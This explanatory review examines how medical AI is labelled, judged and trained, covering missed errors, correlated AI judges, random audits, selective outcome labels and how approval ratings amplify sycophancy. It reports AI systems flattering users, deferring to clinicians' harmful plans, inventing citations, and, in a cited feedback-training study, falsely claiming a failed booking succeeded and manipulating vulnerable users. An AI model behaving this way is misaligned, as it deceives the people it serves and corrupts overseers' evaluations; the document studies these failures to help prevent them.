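Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that ordinary reward models can't identify contested answers while scoring them. In two datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers, annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% and 24% of pairs. The models did slightly worse than chance at identifying the strongly contested pairs, even when the team trained them on every annotator's vote. They often predicted a clear winner where annotators had split.

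Reward models did better when they were trained to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average. These models ranked a contested pair above an uncontested one 58% to 65% of the time. This is better than random selection, but an operator who relied on it would still miss many contested answers.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove. In their model, raters' opinions of an answer vary around an average r with standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers it to another answer with values r′ and s′ is:

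P(preferred) = Φ((r − r′) / √(s² + s′²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every average and standard deviation leaves this chance unchanged, so people's choices alone can't determine which set of values is right. Adding two rough quality labels for each answer solves the problem. Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1. If half the raters call an answer good and 84% call it acceptable, its average and standard deviation are both 1. If 98% call it acceptable instead, the standard deviation is only about 0.5. Adding such labels improved the reward models on four datasets, though the labels came from other models, not people.

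Zhang and colleagues examined the contested pairs by hand and found that errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Length, format and unclear requests were often the cause. If experts give a single overall rating, disagreement-weighted sampling could send them many disputes about style. An operator who wants accuracy should therefore base the disagreement score on ratings of correctness.

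The operator can also choose who gives the next rating, which matters because a disagreement between careful raters is more informative than one between careless raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes methods that estimate each rater's reliability and then select the comparison and the rater together.

### Errors that nobody disputes

If every rater misses an error, the ratings show no disagreement and the answer looks safe. In the invented example, this happens in 5% of agreed answers. Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbot answers to medical questions suggests the rate can be much higher.

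Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They read 1,741 passages containing factual claims, usually with several people reading each passage. An AI judge, GPT‑5, read the passages too. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 passages to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers.

| Why the passage went to review | Passages |
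|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the AI judge reported an error | 389 |
| The chatbot's instructions called for an error, but neither the annotators nor the judge reported one | 35 |
| Annotators reported an error that the judge missed | 8 |

An operator who looked only for disagreement among people would have reviewed the 402 passages in the top row, but most of the 834 passages contained errors.

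| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error confirmed | 692 (83%) | 596 (71%) |
| No error | 120 | 172 |
| Two reviewers gave different verdicts | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement where two people reviewed the same passage | 81% | 67% |

Cecil and Freedman don't say how many of the 389 passages flagged only by the judge contained errors, but their totals imply a minimum. Medical experts confirmed errors in all but 142 of the 834 passages. Even if all 142 were among the 389, the other 247 contained errors. The annotators had agreed on about 1,340 passages, nearly always that there was no error, so at least 18% of those agreements were wrong. Under the fact-checkers' stricter verdicts, the minimum is 11%. At the 18% rate, 144 of the 800 agreed answers in the invented example would be wrong, and reviewing only the split answers would miss nearly two-thirds of all the errors.

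This was not apparent from how often the annotators agreed. Two annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but mostly because neither reported an error. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.15 (Krippendorff's alpha). An individual annotator caught about 20% of the errors that reviewers later confirmed, and medical professionals caught fewer than the other annotators.

The reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Their agreement was barely better than chance once corrected in the same way, partly because so few of the passages they saw were free of errors. They also saw comments from the annotators and the judge, which may have persuaded some of them. But in 65% of their verdicts, the medical experts reported an error before reading any comments, and in 35% they reported a major one.

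The AI judge was much better than a single annotator at finding errors, but it missed 29% of those confirmed by medical experts and 20% of those confirmed by fact-checkers. About one in ten of its reports was a false alarm. When Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge again, it missed 33% and 26%, and a judge built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash missed 41% and 35%. The true miss rates are probably higher, because these figures count only errors that someone or something had already flagged.

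A similar pattern appeared in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers with expert labels. Medical experts reviewed 65 passages that the original experts had labeled correct but the judge had not, and confirmed errors in 78% of them. Some errors were trivial, such as a claim about stirrups during a test in pregnancy, while others could have caused harm. Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition of error than the dataset's creators, which partly explains the disagreement.

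Errors can also go unnoticed when AI judges agree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would recognise that something was missing. AI judges from four companies graded the replies, and two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 without seeing the judges' grades.

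All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those and the other clinician 84%. Disagreement between the judges was still informative, since the stricter clinician rejected 10 of the 13 replies they split on. But an operator who reviewed only those 13 would have missed the eight replies that every judge approved and the same clinician rejected. The sample is small, and the clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 replies, so the 74% partly reflects one person's standard.

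Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The formula behind these estimates also applies to physicians who trained in the same way, though neither study measured physicians.

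### Random audits and a different kind of checker

Supporters can accept this evidence and still sample by disagreement, as long as they reserve some full reviews for answers chosen at random. An unnoticed error has a known probability of review only in such a random audit. Cecil and Freedman did not review a random sample, so no one knows how many errors remain in the 907 passages they never sent to reviewers. If a random audit of 100 of those passages had found ten errors, the estimate for all 907 would have been about 90.

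A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 50 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain none. Auditing 300 answers without finding an error would lower that limit to about 1%. The operator can collect these answers over several months, provided the model and its users don't change much.

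Random audits take many reviews to find each error, and an AI judge can reduce that number. Suppose the judge in the invented example flags 28 of the 40 errors the experts missed, along with 12 false alarms. Reviewing those 40 flagged answers would find 28 errors, while 50 random reviews of agreed answers would find two or three. The operator can treat a conflict between the judge and the experts as another form of disagreement and review every such answer. Random audits of the other 760 agreed answers would then estimate how many errors both missed, which is 12 in this example.

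The judge's reports still need human review. If an operator had treated the annotators' unanimous verdicts as correct, only 2% of the errors that Cecil and Freedman's judge reported would have seemed real. The operator might then have switched off a useful judge because it kept finding errors that people had missed.

A new checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from existing checkers, and building it differently doesn't guarantee that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of grading models and found that their errors were still correlated. Giving the checker different information may work better. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* advises clinicians to count a later AI agent's agreement as support only if the agent returned to the source material and added something new, such as evidence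 or a challenge to an unsupported claim. For a drafted note, a checker could compare each statement with the recording of the visit instead of judging whether the note sounds plausible.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes judges share before relying on their votes. Random audits can supply that set because they include answers that every checker approved. But an audit misses any error its reviewers can't recognise. If all the experts share an outdated rule, neither an audit nor a panel discussion would catch it, and only patients' outcomes could show that it is wrong.

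## Do approval ratings teach models to agree, and are experts exempt?

Of the two finished models in the running example, the one that always agrees with physicians earns more approval. In practice, an operator starts with one model, which sometimes agrees with a physician's mistake and sometimes corrects it, and needs to know whether training on approval will make it agree with mistakes more often. Shapira and colleagues answered this for the training goal given earlier, maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model.

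### How training raises the rate of agreement

That goal has an exact solution. The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

β is the optimisation strength. Take the questions on which the physician is wrong, and use the approval rates as rewards: 0.75 for agreement and 0.45 for correction. Suppose the old model agrees with the wrong opinion 20% of the time, which is odds of one to four, or 0.25. With β at 5, training multiplies these odds by e^(5 × 0.30), or about 4.5. The new odds are 1.12, so the trained model agrees about 53% of the time.

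The table shows the result for other starting rates and strengths, with the same gap of 0.30 between the two rewards.

| Old model agrees with wrong opinions | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.3% | 4.3% | 17% |
| 20% of the time | 25% | 53% | 83% |
| 50% of the time | 57% | 82% | 95% |

A model that almost never agrees with a mistaken physician is fairly unlikely to learn to do so under moderate training, because it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce. Models that are already uncertain are most at risk.

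Real answers don't all earn one of two rewards, so Shapira and colleagues state the result more generally:

rise in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false view and 0 otherwise, and r is the answer's reward. The covariance and average both cover the old model's answers to that question. Agreement rises whenever the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. In the example, the weights are about 42.5 for agreement and 9.5 for correction. Dividing the covariance of 5.3 by the average weight of 16.1 gives the same rise of 33 percentage points.

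Under light training, agreement with false views rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones on prompts that express those views, and falls if they earn a lower one. An operator can check this simpler condition, called the mean-gap condition, by scoring a sample of both kinds of answer.

Average approval can be a poor guide to the effect of heavy training, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one correction in 20 is worded so well that every physician approves of it, while the rest have an approval rate of 42%. Corrections still average about 45% approval, and training at β = 5 still raises agreement. At β = 15, the rare excellent corrections outweigh everything else, and agreement falls. A few very flattering answers can also outweigh the rest and raise agreement.

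The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the operator used the classifier's log-odds scores (about 1.1 and −0.2) instead of the approval rates, the same β of 5 would take the model from 20% agreement to 99%. Some operators skip this training and instead have a model write several answers, then show the user the one with the highest predicted reward, but this also favors agreement. In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the physician sees a correction only if all the answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance of seeing agreement is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and with ten it is 89%.

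### Rewards learned from comparisons

When people compare two answers instead of rating one, only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them can make the average rewards for agreement and correction differ. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer in these pairs determines whether agreement or correction gets the higher average reward.

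Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with corrections. They prefer each of the first nine to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is plainly dangerous and they reject it 99% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of all pairs, yet the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.09, so corrections earn the higher average reward. Raters who strongly reject the worst agreeing answers can offset a mild general preference for agreement. Expert users are well placed to reject such answers when they recognise the danger, but in these cases the dangerous view is their own.

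Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, though they did not test this. A rater who shares the user's misconception will mark a correction as an error, and the user is the rater most certain to share it. If they are right, a hospital that has physicians rate the answers to their own questions is using the arrangement most likely to produce sycophancy. It could reduce the effect by having other physicians rate some of the same answers.

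### An agreement penalty

One remedy leaves the ratings alone and changes the reward. For prompts that contain a false view, the operator subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, the operator subtracts nothing. In the running example, λ is 0.30, equal to the gap between the two approval rates, and the trained model still agrees with wrong opinions 20% of the time. The penalty doesn't reduce that rate, which has to come down by other means. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this penalty leaves the trained model closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

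Knowing where to apply the penalty is harder, because the formula assumes that the operator can tell which users are wrong and which answers endorse the error. Subtracting 0.30 from every agreeing answer would also discourage the model from agreeing with the 850 physicians who are right. An operator who could pick out the 150 wrong opinions would already have much of the information that approval ratings lack. Detecting agreement can also be hard, since an answer can endorse a view by omission, and training may produce endorsements that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a model, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

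To test the mechanism, the team took general-knowledge questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that went along with the user scored higher on average. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

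These reward models preferred the correction in most cases. The 30–40% figure may overstate or understate the preference for agreement itself, because the instructions that produced the two sets of answers also changed their tone. The people whose ratings trained the reward models were not professionals judging their own cases.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Training can only amplify a preference that is in the data, so the size of that preference matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) audited three public datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label for 92% of 299 answers.

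The gap in the next table is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to choose as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
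| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall lean toward agreeable answers is weak, and that much of it occurs where agreeing is correct. In all three datasets, the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable. These findings are evidence against the idea that people reward flattery regardless of the facts.

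A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect once training amplifies it. In HH-RLHF, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that learned only this average would give agreement a reward advantage of 0.35, slightly more than in the running example. At β = 5, that would raise a model's agreement rate from 20% to about 60%. The calculation is crude because it applies an average over all claims to the false ones, but a reward model can make the same mistake. If most of the agreement in its training data is with valid claims, it may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

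On invalid moral claims, the lean toward agreement was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, which suggests that how an operator collects judgements can matter more than people's general taste for agreement. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to feedback from expert users, because its voters judge answers to questions they chose to ask, though none of the three consists of professionals at work. The lean in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

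Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't automatically remove the pressure to agree. In the same study, the team looked for grading criteria, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that led a judge to favour validation, then trained a small model on them. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played these values down. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. Professional products often supply this kind of context, such as the user's specialty and past requests.

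### An accurate assistant with lower ratings

Preference data shows which of two answers people choose, but not how they feel about an assistant that keeps contradicting them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, the soft version to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard version to agree even if that made it less accurate. The fourth version had no special instructions. They first tested each version on neutral exam questions, then on questions where a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer.

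| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns use different question sets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. All four versions had similar levels of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how reliably they kept a correct answer.

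Naveed and Fain then had 200 people in the US discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the version without instructions, which people also trusted more. People ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions.

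However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on three benchmarks. Ratings like these would give an operator a reason to make a blunt model more agreeable, but little reason to make an already agreeable model more sycophantic. They also wouldn't show if a model had become more sycophantic, since people rated the version that kept only 8.7% of its answers correct about as highly as the version without instructions.

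The ratings come from discussions of opinions, where there was no correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it. If tone was the main cause, an operator could make corrections more welcome without making fewer of them. The participants were lay users, so the result is not direct evidence of how a cardiologist would react to an unwelcome answer about a patient.

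### The GPT‑4o update

The best-documented case from a live product also involves the general public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

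Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no release test measured directly. OpenAI released the model because of the users' ratings, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was clear enough that the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

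In this failure, ratings helped train the model, and similar ratings from the live trial then counted as evidence that the training had worked. A model that has learned to please its users will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the trial ratings could not expose a fault that the training ratings had caused. Only the testers, who judged the model's behaviour independently of the ratings, noticed a warning sign.

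The case doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same update without the new reward. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users tire of, but not with a wrong belief that they never discover.

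Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over a model's behaviour even if live trials looked good.

### A warning from simulated users

Researchers had described this danger before the GPT‑4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they rated the conversation poorly if they heard about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

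In another setting, users asked for encouragement in harmful habits, and only some of them rewarded the model for giving it. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98% sound advice. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often got no worse.

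Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, not how often real people give it. The 2% result still matters for professional products. Even if most of a hospital's physicians are careful, their ratings will outweigh those of the few who approve anything that confirms their view only if the model treats all physicians alike. A model that can tell them apart could correct the careful ones, agree with the rest, and still get an excellent average rating.

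### Models that defer to clinicians

Models already defer to professionals, whatever the cause. Besides running the diagnostic tests described earlier, Lopez and colleagues gave the models a clinician's plan containing harmful steps, which expert raters had classified by potential harm. On average, the models repeated 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm, and 32% of those that could cause death, at least once in 20 runs. These figures fell to 10% and 5% when the team counted only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs.

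In another test, a simulated clinician disputed each model's diagnosis. Some models changed their diagnosis in response to almost any argument, while others hardly ever did.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis after a good argument | Abandoned the right diagnosis after a misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

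If an operator tested only correct arguments, GPT-4o's perfect score in the first column would look like openness to correction. The model in the bottom row has the opposite fault, ignoring about three-quarters of the good arguments. An operator who wants less sycophancy should therefore measure both columns. In the running example, physicians are right 85% of the time, so a model that never yields to them would reject a lot of correct information.

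A simple change to the clinician's message helped with some of these problems. When the message began by admitting a lack of confidence in the reasoning, models recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost to misleading input, and kept the benefit of good input. Among steps that could cause moderate harm, the share that models repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24% to about 1%. Lopez and colleagues suspect that models defer because developers train them for consumer use, but the study compared finished models and did not examine their training.

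Claiming expertise can make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions. With a plain "I think the correct answer is…", the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.1 fell by 4 percentage points. When the user first claimed to be a medical expert, it fell by 20. For Mistral Large 3 the drops were 7 and 19 points, while GPT-OSS-120b lost less than 2 points either way. Most of the extra loss in accuracy disappeared when the developer stated the user's expertise in the model's standing instructions and the user's message contained only the suggestion. A company that builds a product for physicians can therefore reduce the risk by putting that information in the standing instructions.

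Other tests found almost no effect of claimed expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The models chose the user's wrong answer 64% of the time on average, and the rate was nearly the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. Christophe and colleagues got a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but a Qwen model of the same size deferred about twice as much to the supposed expert. The effect seems to depend on the model family, so an operator has to test its own model.

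Models can also adopt a wrong diagnosis from patients who claim no expertise. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models played the clinician while a patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23% of cases overall, and in 32% when it closely resembled the right one. When a competent physician is wrong, the diagnosis is also most likely to be close to the right one.

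### What professionals' satisfaction follows

Experts could still be exempt in the sense that matters most for training if they judged the quality of answers well enough to mark down bad agreement. A small hospital study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five physicians in Israel to rate answers to difficult questions about their own patients. In the first stage, the physicians questioned three AI systems and knew which one they were rating. In the second, they submitted new questions and received four answers to each in the same format, one from a human researcher and three from AI systems, without knowing which was which.

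The physicians gave the AI answers a median overall rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages, with no significant difference (p = 0.90). Knowing the source, or having run the conversation themselves, did not noticeably change their satisfaction. They rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, new information and clarity.

The researchers made a more troubling finding when they looked up every source the answers cited. About 65% of those from GPT-o1 did not exist, while OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system, invented none. The physicians were about equally satisfied with both. Across all the AI answers, satisfaction had only weak and inconsistent links to the quality of the references. A busy physician may reasonably judge the advice without checking the references, and the advice may have been sound even when the references were not. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure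 whether the answers were medically correct or whether they agreed with what the physician already thought. With five raters, the study also can't rule out modest differences. It does show that specialists can rate an answer highly without noticing a serious fault that a quick search would reveal.

Scientists are just as easily swayed when they judge expert work. In a randomised trial reported in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators scored reviews of research papers, and the experimenters had padded some of the reviews with text that added nothing. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. The bias affected senior evaluators about as much as ordinary reviewers. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour length, just as it could learn to favour agreement.

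### Whether professionals approve more of agreement

There is very little direct evidence on whether professionals give better ratings to a chatbot that shares their mistaken view. Even the research on lay users is recent. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy, and none of the studies in its sample had examined how people perceive sycophantic answers.

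The closest studies of professionals concern trust in simpler AI recommendations. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. *‘Just like I thought’* reports the same for Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust.

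An expert's preference for agreement need not come from vanity. Suppose a physician and a model are each right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A sensible physician will therefore approve of agreement more readily than of correction, and over many cases that habit serves patients well. Whatever the physician's motive, a model rewarded in this way learns to agree. Once it has learned to copy the physician, its agreement is no longer independent evidence that the physician is right, but the physician may continue to trust it as much as before.

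Professionals respond to accuracy, but not reliably. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. If a model with these users were right 85% of the time, about 10% of the recommendations they accepted would be wrong, and almost two-thirds of those they rejected would be right. An operator who treated rejections as errors would therefore mostly discourage correct advice.

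More expertise seems to help a little. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, but those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to follow it. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experienced clinicians trust AI less than their junior colleagues do. Yet individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were right. General scepticism lowers approval of good and bad answers alike, so by itself it does not narrow the gap in approval between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them.

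Given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that experts are exempt, but the studies don't show how much more often an operator's own users approve of agreement than of correction when those users are wrong. The operator needs that number and can measure it with cases that have a stated opinion, a rating and a trustworthy reference label. If the true approval rates were 75% for agreement and 45% for correction, as in the running example, about 40 cases of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Physicians in that example are wrong only 15% of the time, so finding those 80 cases would mean establishing the correct answer in more than 500. Detecting a 10-point gap would take nearly ten times as many cases, and training could still amplify a gap that small.

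## When is a recorded outcome a truer label than an expert's judgement?

To measure how often its physicians approve of wrong answers, an operator first has to find out which answers were wrong. It can ask other experts or look up what later happened to the patients. Medical outcomes may be a less safe guide than they seem, because they often also reflect the earlier judgements of doctors, who decide which patients to test and how to treat them.

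### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

Slides on the National Academies website sum up the case for outcomes as "Algorithms should learn from nature, not humans". They present a study of knee osteoarthritis, which radiologists grade from X-rays. At the same grade, Black patients and patients with low incomes report more pain than others. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the grade leaves out damage inside the knee.

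Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team that included the computer scientist Jure Leskovec tried to separate these explanations. The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The network had no information about the patient's life, so it could predict pain only from what was visible in the image.

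The team trained the network on data from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others. Black patients scored an average of 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point pain scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points.

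| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Between less and more education | 8% | 30% |

The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial and income group, so its advantage can't come only from recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the team left all Black patients out of the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

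The result could affect treatment. Suppose surgeons consider a knee replacement only for patients with severe pain and severe visible damage. If they measured damage with the network instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The team did not test whether surgery would help these extra patients, and couldn't say which features of the X-ray the network used.

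Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", which is a stronger claim than the results support. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Still, a model trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook the damage those grades miss, and a panel of radiologists using the same scale would probably not have noticed.

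This study suited outcome labels unusually well because its patients had joined a research project that collected both X-rays and pain scores, whether or not a doctor suspected a problem. Hospital records usually include an outcome like this only if a doctor suspected a problem first.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Suppose the physicians in the running example suspect a disease in 300 of the 1,000 cases and order a test only for those patients. They are wrong about 50 of the 300, and they miss the disease in 100 of the other 700. The operator has outcomes only for the 300. A model that corrected the 50 false alarms but agreed with the physicians in all 100 cases they missed would score 100% on those outcomes, the same as the accurate model.

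Selective labels are outcome labels that exist only for cases that someone earlier decided to test, treat or follow up. They can hide errors. Worse, if doctors choose whom to test using information the model doesn't have, training on the results can teach the model the opposite of the truth.

In an invented group of 2,000 emergency patients, half have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and half have an abnormal one. In each half, 100 patients have a heart problem that doesn't show on an ECG. Another 200 patients with abnormal ECGs have a problem that does. When the ECG is abnormal, doctors test 80% of patients, whether or not they are ill. When it is normal, doctors go by symptoms and test 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

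| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 ill (10%) | 300 of 1,000 ill (30%) |
| Tested patients | 80 of 170 ill (47%) | 240 of 800 ill (30%) |
| Untested patients | 20 of 830 ill (2%) | 60 of 200 ill (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that people with a normal ECG are at higher risk than people with an abnormal one. Among the untested patients, where a second opinion could find missed cases, the reverse is true. The tested group shows this pattern because doctors rarely test someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, and they are often right to worry.

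The usual correction is to weight each tested patient by one divided by their chance of being tested. If the operator estimates that chance from the ECG alone, every tested patient with a normal ECG gets the same weight, and the illness rate in that group stays at 47%. If the operator can also use recorded symptoms, the 80 ill patients each get a weight of 1.25 and the 90 healthy ones a weight of 10. The weighted totals are then 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, which match the true numbers.

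Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real patients when they studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, which involves threading a tube into the heart's arteries. At the hospital in the study, 2,157 patients had catheterisation within ten days of an emergency visit, while 42,671 had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

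The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. For the untested patients, they checked whether the models' scores predicted a major cardiac event within 30 days. They also used patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their heart arteries imaged, to train a separate model for each type of the syndrome. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and anything lower means the model tends to rank patients the wrong way round.

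| What the model learned to predict | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Major cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.74–0.77 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Complete or near-complete blockage of an artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.64 | 0.69 |
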